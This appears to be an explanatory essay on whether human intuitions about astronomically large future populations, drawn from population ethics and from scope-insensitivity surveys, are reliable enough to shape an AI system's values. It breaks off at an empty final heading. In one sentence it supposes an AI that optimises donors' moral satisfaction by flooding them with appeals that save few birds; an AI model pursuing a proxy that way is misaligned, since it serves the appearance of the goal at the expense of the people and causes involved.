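# How reliable are human intuitions about vast futures, and should AI be guided by them?

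## What would make a judgment about a vast future reliable?

Human intuitions about vast futures are the immediate judgments people make about outcomes that involve far more people, or last far longer, than anything anyone has lived through. Philosophers have used such judgments for decades to test theories of value. They matter for AI because some proposals for aligning it (making its aims match what is good, or what people want) would have a system pursue what people value. Over a long enough time, the system would apply those values to cases nobody had in mind when forming them.

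Suppose such a system has to choose between two plans for the long run. One gives ten billion excellent lives for certain. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a billion billion (10¹⁸) excellent lives, and otherwise gives none. On average, the gamble gives a trillion lives, a hundred times as many as the sure thing. Many people will still feel drawn to the ten billion. They may be sensibly cautious about long odds, or they may have concluded after reflection that another billion billion good lives add rather little after the first ten billion. They may also grasp 10¹⁸ only as "a lot". We can't tell which from their choice alone, and a designer would want to treat these cases very differently.

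### How large the futures are

Numbers like 10¹⁸ are ordinary in this literature. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) estimates at least 10¹⁶ future lives even if humanity never leaves Earth. A billion people living at any one time, over the roughly billion years that the planet stays habitable, gives 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

If humans settle space, the figure rises to 10³⁴ years of human life, assuming one star in a thousand has a planet that can house a billion people for a billion years. Bostrom's largest estimate supposes that future minds run on computers instead of biological brains. It comes to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The estimate rests on guesses that one star can power 10⁴² computer operations a second, that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, and that the average star lasts five billion years.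 Bostrom also gives this total as 10⁷¹ operations. But at 10¹⁷ operations a second, 10⁷¹ operations give 10⁵⁴ *seconds* of experience, not years, so one of the two figures seems to be wrong by a factor of about thirty million, which isn't obvious from looking at them.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use three scenarios from Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?*: humanity stays on Earth, settles the Solar System, or spreads across the Milky Way. Each has a version with digital minds and one without, making six scenarios in total. In the most modest, humanity lasts about a million years, in line with other mammal species, with ten billion lives per century.

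All of these figures describe what could happen if people or digital minds filled the available room. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) instead estimates that fewer than 30 billion more people will be born if fertility everywhere settles at the recent US level of 1.66 children per woman. About 120 billion births have already happened, which would be four-fifths of all the births there will ever be. Geruso and Spears offer this scenario as an illustration, not a forecast, but two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is too low to sustain the population.

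| Future | Main assumptions | Lives still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Low fertility (Geruso and Spears) | 1.66 children per woman, worldwide and sustained | under 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Earth, lifespan of a mammal species (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ lives a century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, while habitable (Bostrom) | a billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ |
| Solar System, biological (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ lives a century for ten billion years | 10²⁷ |
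| Milky Way, biological (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ lives a century for ten trillion years | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10³⁴ lives a century for ten trillion years | 10⁴⁵ |
| Reachable universe, digital (Bostrom) | minds running on star-powered computers | 10⁵² |

The range covers more than forty powers of ten. Averaging over it still gives a number far beyond human scale, because the largest future that gets any credence outweighs the rest. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01 per cent credence in biological humans filling the Milky Way alone adds 10³² to the expected number of lives. Newberry estimates an expected total of around 10³⁰, which extreme pessimism about expansion into space lowers only to about 10²⁸.

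These estimates directly affect priorities. Bostrom concludes from the smallest of the three that cutting the risk of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that researchers have inflated estimates of this kind. He may be right, but even the table's lowest figure, thirty billion people, is more than anyone can picture.

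### Intuitions, targets and ways of ranking worlds

Someone has an intuition when a case or claim seems true or false to them before they have worked through any argument about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) compares this to an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after one has measured them. Similarly, a claim may still seem true to a person who has good reasons to reject it, so intuitions can differ from beliefs. It is hard to measure intuitions separately from beliefs in experiments. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, acknowledge that their studies mostly record what people believe, and suppose that those beliefs usually arose without much reflection.

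A value target is the account of what is good or wanted that developers build or train an AI system to pursue. Scope is the size of what someone is valuing, such as a number of lives or years. A population axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes differing in who exists, how many exist and how well they live. Any value target that covers the long run has a population axiology, even if its designers didn't write it down, because almost everything a powerful system could do over centuries would change who comes to exist.

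Two common axiologies are the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view, on which it is the average welfare of the people in it. For example, one world might have 10 people with a welfare of 100 each, and another 2,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, where a life is worth living if its welfare is above zero. The larger world is better on the total view, because its total welfare is 2,000 rather than 1,000, but worse on the average view, because its average is 1 rather than 100.

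However many excellent lives the first world holds, enough people at a welfare of 1 will outweigh them. This is the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a large population with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to it in 1984, and it has become a standard example. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* includes it among sample cases meant to evoke an intuition, in a version that starts from ten billion people with a high quality of life.

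The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has its own problem. Caviola and colleagues describe ten extremely unhappy people joined by an eleventh who is slightly less unhappy. If the ten have a welfare level of −100 and the eleventh has −90, the average rises from −100 to about −99. On the average view, the world has improved, even though the only change is the addition of a miserable life.

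### Testing without an answer key

An experienced nurse who senses that a newborn has sepsis soon learns from lab tests whether the hunch was right, but no test can show whether 10¹⁸ barely good lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued that we should dismiss philosophical intuition altogether because it can't be independently checked in this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fair reply. If every source of belief needs a second source to vouch for it, then the second needs a third, and eyesight fails the demand along with everything else. A weaker demand survives, though. Positive evidence that a source is unreliable counts against trusting it, even where nobody can check its verdicts one by one. So the practical course is to look for symptoms, and four kinds are worth looking for. Passing all four would not make a judgment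 true, since a thermometer can be perfectly steady and still read ten degrees high. Failing is more informative. (Whether intuitions about enormous numbers deserve any weight to begin with is a separate dispute.)

A reliable judgment should respond to the features that matter on the judge's own view. Someone who sincerely holds the average view makes no error by ignoring how many people a world contains, but should notice how well they live. It would be unfair to call people unreliable just because they aren't totalists.

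Reliable judgments should also stay the same when only the wording or order of the questions changes. Bedke describes an experiment by Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) on trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it toward one. On average, participants slightly disagreed with acting when the option mentioned the one person's death, but slightly agreed when it mentioned the five people saved. Approval also depended on where a case came in the sequence.

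Bedke warns against reading too much into such results. The participants rated how much they approved of an action, which is not quite the same as judging it permissible, and people can reliably judge something good while varying in how good they judge it to be. This is a reasonable defence of everyday moral judgment, but it helps much less with vast futures, where the whole question is often one of degree. Nearly everyone agrees that 10¹⁸ excellent lives would be better than ten billion if both were certain, but whether to take the one-in-a-million gamble depends on how much better. If changing a verb in the question can change people's answers about how much better, an AI trained on those answers will partly learn the effects of the question's wording.

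A third check is whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. A person may say that every life counts the same however many others are at stake, and then put the same value on saving 2,000 lives as on saving 1,000. At least one of these answers must be wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that most of a person's intuitions don't conflict, and that we should be suspicious only where inconsistency can be demonstrated. This offers little reassurance about population ethics, where it has been demonstrated. Greaves reports in *Population axiology* that, for several sets of intuitively compelling conditions, philosophers have proved that no axiology can satisfy the whole set.

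Finally, a judgment should survive information and reflection. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports an experiment that shows how this differs from mere responsiveness. British participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which step down was worse. In the first group, 23 per cent picked the step from 80 per cent dying to extinction. A second group first read a short text that asked them to consider the long-term consequences and noted that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, while an extinct species could not. In that group, 50 per cent picked the step to extinction. A third group was told that survival would lead to a very long future better than today in every way, and 77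 per cent of them picked that step.

The jump to 77 per cent reflects well on participants, because they had a new fact about how good the future would be, and on most views that fact matters. The jump from 23 to 50 per cent is more worrying. That text told participants little they could not have worked out themselves, so many of the original answers apparently did not take the future into account. An AI developer who asked only the unprompted question would have recorded a preference that about a quarter of the sample might have abandoned after reading one paragraph.

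### Two reasons for a flat answer

Someone who values a future of 10¹⁸ good lives hardly more than a future of 10¹⁶ shows scope insensitivity, which means that valuations change little or not at all when the scope changes greatly. The term only describes the answers and doesn't explain them. The person may not have taken in the difference between the numbers, or may have understood it and concluded, on reflection, that the extra people add little.

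Philosophers have worked out the second position in some detail. Greaves describes variable value theories, on which each additional person counts for less as the population grows. In one version the value of a world is its average welfare multiplied by a function g(n) of the number of people n, and g climbs steeply at first and then flattens out beneath a ceiling. A made-up example is

g(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/10¹²),

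which never reaches a trillion however large n becomes. Hold average welfare fixed. Doubling a population from 100 billion to 200 billion then raises the value of the world by about 83 per cent. Going from 10¹⁶ people to 10¹⁸ raises it by a hundredth of one per cent. So a careful believer in this formula and a person who heard both numbers as "lots" would give the same answer to the survey.

The believer is also not making a mistake by being unmoved by the astronomical estimates. Tarsney and Thomas note in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that arguments from scale are quite strong if the value of a world is the sum of what each individual contributes, but the believer denies that value works this way.

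Asking about smaller numbers helps distinguish the two explanations. On the formula above, adding 2,000 good lives to the 120 billion so far is worth almost exactly twice as much as adding 1,000, because the curve is practically a straight line over so short a stretch. The average view gives nearly the same ratio, provided the added people are better off than average. A ceiling on the value of populations can therefore explain indifference between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ lives, but not between 1,000 and 2,000. If someone is indifferent in both cases, there must be another explanation, and failure to register the number is an obvious candidate.

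Developers who gather human values into a value target need to know why people give flat answers, which barely change as the number of people at stake grows. If people failed to register the number, the remedy is to ask a better question or give the answer less weight. If they rejected the number's importance, scaling their answers up in proportion would replace their view with the total view, which they rejected. Correcting every flat answer would therefore mean choosing a population axiology on the public's behalf without telling anyone, while correcting none would mean training a system on arithmetic mistakes in an unknown share of cases.

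Real samples probably contain both sorts of people. They will also contain some who don't believe the number in the question, which is a reasonable reaction given what Geruso and Spears found about birth rates.

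## Do people's valuations keep pace with large numbers?

Many people misjudge the relative size of large numbers even when they aren't being asked what a million birds or a billion lives are worth. In *Estimating Large Numbers*, Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013) asked American adults to place numbers in the range from a million to a trillion on a line. About half placed them roughly correctly. Nearly all the others put one million about halfway between a thousand and a billion, then spaced the numbers evenly within each half.

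On a metre-long line from a thousand to a billion, one million belongs one millimetre from the left-hand end. Some people put it halfway along, as though "thousand, million, billion, trillion" were equal steps in a count. On their line, 500 million sits at about 75 centimetres, only one and a half times as far along as one million, when it should be 500 times as far.

In imaginary scenarios, the same people also tended to be too optimistic about political strategies that would do very little. This makes sense if they think a plan that deals with a million cases out of a billion would solve half the problem.

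The more accurate half may use a similar shortcut. A follow-up, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found breaks near the thousand, million and billion marks in most or all participants. Accurate people exaggerated the differences between numbers that share a scale word, while inaccurate people pulled those numbers towards the middle of the category. The problem probably starts when a single comparison spans several scale words, as any comparison between today's population and that of a settled galaxy must. Size alone doesn't seem to cause it, since *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* reports almost the same error on number lines that run to thousands (0.06 on its measure) as on those that run to millions (0.07).

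People have similar difficulty with long stretches of time. *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception* (Resnick, Davatzes and colleagues, 2017) reports that students are fairly good at putting events in the Earth's history in order but misjudge the gaps between them. In the study, geology students drew ten timelines on the same one-metre ruler, starting with their own lives and ending with the planet's 4.6 billion years, and marked every earlier timeline on each new one. They then understood geologic time better than classmates who did a standard exercise on rock layers. This kind of practice helps, but few people who answer a survey about the far future will have had any.

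### Restating totals per person

Government spending is a good test because the numbers are large and there are right answers. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022) showed about 400 people the costs of eight programmes under time pressure, then asked them to rank the programmes by cost from memory and paid them for accuracy. One group saw national totals, such as $3 billion, while the other saw the same costs per head, such as $10.

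Eight programmes make 28 pairs. On average, people who saw totals put 17.9 pairs in the right order, and people who saw costs per head put 19.2. Guessing would get 14 right, so the second group beat chance by about a third more than the first. In another experiment, participants choosing which of two programmes to fund picked the cheaper one 63 per cent of the time with totals and 69 per cent with costs per head. Some pairs differed in more than price, so choosing the more expensive programme wasn't always a mistake.

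Dividing two costs by the population leaves their ratio unchanged, so restating them per person would make no difference if people sensed only ratios. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues tested this in March 2020 with two sizes of Covid relief, one twenty times the other. Increasing a payment from $1,200 to $24,000 per person raised its rated effectiveness by about 36 points out of 100, while increasing a national package from $100 billion to $2 trillion raised its rating by only about 10. A personal payment differs from a national package in other ways, but the ranking experiment also worked when the researchers expressed costs in "capitol domes", an unfamiliar unit worth $20 million. Smaller numbers seem easier to tell apart even when the unit means nothing to people.

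Restating a number can also change what people support. In *Too Big to Comprehend?* (2019), support for a spending bill was no lower when it cost $718 billion than when it cost $718 million, but people did respond to the cost when it was presented in a different format. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* reports that showing average instead of total wealth for the richest tenth of Americans and for everyone else raised support for redistribution by 0.9 points on a scale from −5 to +5, even though the distribution was the same.

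The number of lives in a vast future is hard to make small by dividing it among the people alive today. With 10¹⁸ future lives and about eight billion people, each person's share is still about 125 million lives.

### Birds, drinking water and floods

Someone who misplaces a million on a number line may not undervalue a million lives. To test whether people do, studies ask them to value something and vary only the amount. Environmental economists have run many of these studies because they use surveys to put a price on things nobody sells, such as wildlife. They call the method contingent valuation, and its usual measure is willingness to pay, the most a person says they would give up for the good.

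In the best-known study, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992) used questionnaires to ask shoppers at two malls what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl die. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The median was $25 in all three groups, each of which had just over 280 usable answers.

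Exxon had hired the team after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, expecting the government to use a survey of this kind to calculate damages, so the company stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that Exxon had not influenced the choice of studies or how the team carried them out. Another possible concern is that the team discarded 29 per cent of responses, mostly because people gave no figure or refused in protest. The researchers repeated their tests with looser and stricter rules for discarding answers and report that the conclusions held.

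Carson and Mitchell took far more trouble to explain the numbers in their survey of Herrin, a small Illinois town, reported in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks* (2000). They wanted to know what residents would pay each year to filter out trihalomethanes, chemicals that form when chlorine disinfects drinking water and that slightly raise the risk of cancer. Interviewers spent about half an hour with each of 237 people, showing them a ladder of familiar risks and converting each risk into a number of cigarettes smoked over a lifetime.

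Each resident valued three reductions in risk, either from a set of smaller reductions or from a set of larger ones. The smallest reduction in the first set would prevent 0.04 deaths a year per 100,000 people, and residents offered an average of $3.78 for it. The smallest in the second set would prevent 2.43 deaths, and residents offered an average of $15.23. The
reduction was about 61 times larger, but the payment was only about four times larger. Retellings of this study sometimes describe a 600-fold increase in risk, which doesn't match the published table.

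Residents clearly noticed the numbers. For the smallest reduction of all, 87 per cent would pay nothing, compared with 20 per cent for the largest. But their answers also depended on what else was on the list. Residents offered $23.73 for a reduction of 1.33 deaths when it was the largest in their set, while others offered $15.23 for a reduction of 2.43 deaths when it was the smallest in theirs. Carson and Mitchell suspect that residents answered strategically, because they knew the town would get only one filter and may have overstated what they would pay for the one they wanted. Residents may also simply have offered more for whichever reduction was largest on their list.

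People's valuations of human lives show a similar pattern. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people about aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People were less willing to send the aid when the camp was larger, even though it would save the same number of lives.

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 participants to imagine being a British minister with up to £100,000 for each of several projects to prevent flood deaths. They gave an average of £13,175 to save one person in the UK. For a project that would save 10,812 people, they gave £7.04 per person, or about £76,000 in total. The budget limit explains some of this fall in spending per person, but not the fall between one person and five. Saving five people at the single-person rate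 would have cost about £66,000, which was within budget, yet participants gave only about £15,000.

The same 25 people also read short headlines in a brain scanner about people at risk of dying, or about lottery credits they themselves might lose. Activity in visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of credits but fell with the number of British lives. For foreign lives, it was low for one person, higher for moderate numbers and low again for the largest.

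The sample is small and young, and nearly half of it would have voted Green, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact shapes of these curves. A weaker brain response also doesn't mean that people value the lives less, since participants gave more money in total to save more people even though their brains responded less to larger numbers at home. The comparison with lottery credits is more useful because it suggests that participants could register large numbers when their own winnings were at stake.

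### What the answers imply for a million-fold increase

These studies used different goods, currencies and ranges, so comparing them requires a common measure. Scope elasticity is the percentage change in a valuation for a one per cent change in scope. To estimate it from two answers, take the logarithm of the ratio between the valuations and divide it by the logarithm of the ratio between the quantities:

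elasticity = log(V₂ ÷ V₁) ÷ log(N₂ ÷ N₁)

For the birds, the valuation rose from $80 to $88, a factor of 1.1, while the number of birds rose by a factor of 100. The elasticity is the ratio of the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.095/4.605, or about 0.02. If the elasticity stayed constant, every hundredfold increase in the number of birds would multiply the valuation by 1.1. A million is 100 × 100 × 100, so people would pay 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times as much, or about a third more, to save a million times as many birds.

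The estimate is rough because individual answers in the bird study varied enormously. Calculated from the reported spread, the 95 per cent interval for the elasticity is about −0.05 to 0.10. The study could therefore have missed a small response to the number of birds, but not a proportional one, which would have an elasticity of 1.

For the drinking water, the valuation rose by a factor of 4.03 while the risk reduction rose by a factor of 60.75. The elasticity is the ratio of their logarithms, 1.394/4.107, or 0.34. Comparing the middle reductions in the two sets gives 0.36, and comparing the largest gives 0.33, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual pair. At an elasticity of 0.34, a million-fold increase multiplies the valuation by about 109. That is much better than 1.33, but still about nine thousand times too small for someone who thinks every life saved counts equally.

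Residents' valuations rose more with the size of the reduction when the same person valued several reductions. The elasticity between the smallest and largest reductions was 0.52 in one set and 0.82 in the other. This fits a wider finding that people respond more to numbers when they see the options side by side.

All these extrapolations assume that the elasticity stays constant, which may overstate how much people would value very large numbers of lives. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler fitted their participants' spending with a different curve, on which each tenfold increase in lives adds roughly £13,800. If one life gets £13,000 and the curve continues beyond the budget limit, 10¹⁶ lives get about £234,000 and 10¹⁸ lives get about £261,000, an increase of 12 per cent for a hundred times as many people. With a constant elasticity of 0.19, which also roughly matches their figures for one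 person and for 10,812, the increase would be about 140 per cent. We can't determine from surveys about thousands of lives which curve to use for 10¹⁸, and an AI system that learned from those surveys would have to extend one or the other.

### Four explanations for the flat answers

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that people value a mental prototype. A question about 200,000 birds makes people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their answer reflects how upsetting the picture is. This would explain why the typical shopper offered $25 whatever the number. It fits the Herrin results less well, because residents were asked to imagine the same cancer for every reduction, yet far fewer refused to pay when the reduction was large.

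Kahneman and Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people who offer money for a cause are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling that comes from contributing. In their telephone survey, one group offered an average of $136 for a broad package of environmental services. A second group offered $152 for disaster preparedness alone, which was meant to be part of that package, and a third offered $123 for rescue equipment and staff, a smaller part still.

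Carson (1997) replies in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the first group had little reason to think the package included disaster preparedness. He adds that an economist needn't care why people would pay, as long as they really would. That is reasonable for a government deciding whether to fund a programme, but much less reasonable for deciding what an AI should value, because an AI that pursued donors' satisfaction might do best by sending them a stream of small appeals that save very few birds.

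A third explanation is that people respond to each extra life, but less and less. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle is obvious in a dark room but barely noticeable in a bright one. Some of the numbing may come from how people read numbers. *Money counts* reports that people used to spending larger sums place numbers more accurately on a line, and describes earlier work by Schley and Peters in which accuracy with plain numbers predicted choices about money. If the same holds for lives, part of what looks like diminishing concern is difficulty with numbers, and that part should shrink when the numbers are easier to read.

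People may also attend to proportions. In the refugee study, the lives saved were a smaller share of a larger camp, so the aid looked like less of a solution. The bird questionnaires also gave proportions, describing the three groups of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who read only those labels had little reason to pay much more for the third programme than for the first. The bird study is therefore weaker evidence about large numbers than its fame suggests, because we can't tell how much the answers reflected the numbers rather than the labels.

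For vast futures, judging losses as proportions of the population would be worse than simple numbing. A billion lives is about an eighth of everyone alive today but a ten-millionth of the 10¹⁶ people who might live if humanity lasts on Earth. Someone who judged this way would care less about the same billion deaths the longer they expected humanity to survive.

Probably no single explanation covers all the studies. Spending per life fell steeply in the flood questions even though they gave no percentages, so proportions can't fully explain the pattern. The scanner results are only weak evidence against the idea that people never took in the number, because there were just 25 participants. The prototype account best fits the hurried shoppers, while diminishing sensitivity best fits the people in Herrin, who had half an hour and a visual aid. People may rely on a mental picture when the number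 means little to them, and use the number when someone has helped them understand it.

### The economists' reply

Carson denies that people are insensitive to scope in general. That idea became popular through Kahneman's report that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson found that nobody had published a statistical test of this claim, and when he read the values off Kahneman's original graph, the value for the larger programme was 50 per cent higher.

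He has similar complaints about two other studies that Exxon sponsored. One asked about protecting American wilderness areas and found no significant difference in what people would pay for three areas of different sizes. But it also found that people would pay $28.54 to protect one area with about a tenth of the total acreage, and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas. In the other, Schkade and Payne gave the bird questionnaire to people who thought aloud as they answered. The average answers were $84, $62 and $122 for the three numbers of birds, but a few huge answers distorted them. Without the six largest, the averages are $38, $45 and $61, which rise with the number of birds.

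Carson concedes that the original bird study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity. Trimming its extreme answers produces a statistically significant link between payment and the share of birds saved. But on his fitted line, people pay about $47 even if the programme saves no birds, and only about $8 more for each extra per cent of the population saved.

Most of his case rests on other surveys. He lists more than thirty that found a statistically significant difference between the values that separate groups placed on different amounts of a good. Nineteen of these were about goods that people value largely without using them, such as remote forests or endangered species. Two of the strongest surveys used long face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids. He blames most failures to find a difference on small samples, telephone calls, hurried shoppers or programmes that people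 didn't believe in. In a Kentucky survey, for example, people offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than three-quarters of them, probably because they found the complete programme implausible.

People can also have good reasons for not wanting more. In a survey about raising the level of Mono Lake, Californians valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but the third much less. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers. The respondents had read the question carefully, though their answers would have seemed confused to someone who looked only at the water level.

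This is enough to reject the claim that numbers never matter. The list is weaker evidence of how often they matter, because it accepts results at the ten per cent significance level, includes reanalyses of studies whose authors had reported no effect, and covers only surveys that somebody chose to write up. A scope test is also easy to pass, since it checks only whether people pay more for more of a good. Carson says it can't show how much more they should pay.

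The later dispute is about whether responses to scope are large enough. In 1993, a panel of economists advising the US government wanted answers to such surveys to respond adequately to scope. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, objected that a statistically significant difference may be far too small to be adequate. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, suggested using scope elasticity to judge whether a response is plausible. The table applies this measure to several of the studies above, including three that Carson counts as supporting his view (the water study, the wilderness study and the bird questionnaire answered aloud).

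| What people valued | Increase in scope | Change in average valuation | Scope elasticity | Effect of a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Desvousges and colleagues) | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 | 1.3 times |
| Birds, thinking aloud, six largest answers removed (Carson) | 100 times | $38 to $61 | 0.10 | 4 times |
| Flood deaths in the UK (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler) | 10,812 times | £13,175 to about £76,000 | 0.19 | 14 times |
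| Safer drinking water (Carson and Mitchell) | 61 times | $3.78 to $15.23 | 0.34 | 109 times |
| Wilderness areas (Carson) | about 10 times | $28.54 to $78.90 | 0.44 | about 450 times |

None of these is close to proportional. Carson and Mitchell's curves, fitted to all six risk reductions, come somewhat closer, with elasticities between 0.36 and 0.63 depending on how they handled extreme answers and the order of the list. Risk reductions this small should cost households little compared with their income, and Carson and Mitchell say that standard theory would then predict a nearly proportional response over a fairly wide range. However, they found such a response only for the larger reductions.

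Economic theory rarely predicts an elasticity of exactly 1 for environmental goods, because the first protected wilderness may matter more to someone than the fifty-seventh. This explanation works less well for deaths. It would imply that the last person rescued from a flood matters less than the first, which most people would deny if asked directly.

### Why a price is a poor measure of moral value

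Even a person with perfectly proportional values could not always express them in money. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 to save 200,000 and $80 million to save 2 billion. Few households would pay even $8,000, however much they cared about the birds. Some flattening in what people will pay for very large numbers is therefore inevitable, and it is not evidence about their ethics.

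Income can't explain all of it. A shopper who thought $88 was right for 200,000 birds could have offered 88 cents for 2,000. In Herrin, someone who offered $3.78 for the smallest reduction would have had to pay about $230 a year for one 61 times as large to keep pace. That is a lot for a water bill, but many families could afford it. The imaginary ministers weren't spending their own money, and their spending still flattened between one life and five.

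The amounts people offer to pay also depend on things other than moral concern. People may offer what they consider their fair share of the cost, or offer less because they doubt the programme will work. Carson and Mitchell think residents might have offered significantly more for the same reductions if local officials had urged them to support the filter. A rich person's concern counts for more than a poor person's when researchers average the amounts, and people who don't exist yet can't offer anything.

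An elasticity of 0.02 therefore reflects people's household budgets and their doubts about pond covers as well as how much they think each extra bird matters. A developer who used it to set a value target would be copying all three. Asking people to rate whole civilisations, with no price attached, removes the effect of their budgets, but they still have to make sense of the numbers.

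## How do people compare whole populations?

In nine experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked a total of 5,776 Americans to judge imaginary worlds that differed in how many people lived there and how happy they were. Participants cared about both, but they responded much more to differences in happiness than in number, and at the largest sizes they slightly preferred a smaller happy population to a larger one.

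### How much happiness makes up for suffering

One experiment (Study 1a) described a world of 1,000 people, some of them always as happy as someone falling in love and the rest always as unhappy as someone being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76 per cent, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. Another group said what percentage of each person's life would have to be happy, and their average answer was 75 per cent.

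Being tortured is probably further from neutral than falling in love, so these answers don't show that people give suffering extra moral weight. Study 1c therefore made both experiences mild and told participants that they were equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. The average fell to 62 per cent for populations and 60 for individual lives. The most common answer in both groups was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants said 50 or 51, as someone who weighed happiness and suffering equally would. Many participants therefore showed none of the extra concern for suffering that the average of 62 suggests.

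Even the average may exaggerate that concern. Stijn Bruers was one of two experts who assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. According to David Reinstein's summary of their comments, Bruers points out that participants said what would make a world "overall positive", but never what would make it "overall negative". Suppose someone thinks that a world with between 40 and 60 per cent happy people is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. They would answer 60 to the survey question, but they would also want 60 per cent of people to be unhappy before they called a world bad, so they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally.

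Small differences in this weight can change whether happiness outweighs suffering in the actual world. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, applies the results to the Gallup World Poll, in which people place their own lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). If 5 is neutral and each person counts by their distance from it, total happiness is 1.52 times total suffering in the figures Contestabile uses. The answers in Study 1c imply that suffering should count about 1.5 times as much as happiness (for lives) or 1.6 times (for populations), so the two almost exactly balance. Contestabile uses weights between 1.5 and 3 and concludes that suffering predominates. But the philosopher William MacAskill puts the point at which life becomes worth living much lower, perhaps at 1 or 2, which makes the balance strongly positive with any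 of these weights.

Participants also responded surprisingly little to how intense the feelings were. Study 1b used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with 0 as neutral and mild feelings at −1 and +1. When the happy and unhappy people all had mild feelings, participants wanted 65 per cent of people to be happy. When the unhappy people were in extreme suffering instead, participants wanted 82 per cent to be happy. In a world of 1,000 people, 820 would then feel very slightly better than neutral and 180 would be in the worst suffering imaginable, for a total welfare of 820 − 18,000 = −17,180.

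The suffering was a hundred times worse, but participants only raised the number of happy people they wanted for each unhappy one from 1.8 to 4.5, an elasticity of about 0.2. If they thought the worst suffering imaginable was more than a hundred times worse than mild unhappiness, they should have asked for more than 99 per cent to be happy. It seems likely that they mostly thought about how many people were on each side, and adjusted a little for how those people felt.

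### Judging a world and creating one

People ask for much more happiness when they imagine creating the world themselves. The supplementary materials to the nine experiments include a pilot study of 172 people. In its question, as Contestabile quotes it, participants could push a button to create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and X people who are generally happy, and they said how high X would have to be. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports this ratio correctly but calls it an average, and the question involved only ten people suffering.

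The ratio is about thirty times higher than in Study 1a, even though the suffering in Study 1a was torture. One reason may be that people hold themselves responsible for what they create. In other preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people wanted more happiness when asked about pushing a button than when asked how good the resulting population would be, though they add that differences in framing could explain part of this. The answer format may also matter. A ratio of 100 to 1 looks extreme when people have to enter it as 99 per cent, but 1,000 is an ordinary round number when they are entering a number of people.

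Psychologists Rozin and Royzman (2001) got even more extreme answers in a pilot with 14 participants. Participants considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people benefiting would be enough to change their answer. In another version, one other person would get all the pleasure, and nobody would accept less than 800 minutes of it for the minute of pain.

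Fourteen people are too few to show how common this view is, and someone can refuse to hurt a stranger without thinking the outcome would be bad. If we read their answers as judgments about outcomes anyway, they imply that even 10¹⁸ people enjoying a minute of bliss would not make up for one person's minute of pain. But the average participant in Study 1a accepted a world where about 240 people in 1,000 live in something like constant torture. An AI that could bring populations into existence would be in the position of the person at the button, but its designers might naturally ask people which outcomes are good, and they would get a very different answer than if they asked what people would do at the button.

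### Adding one person

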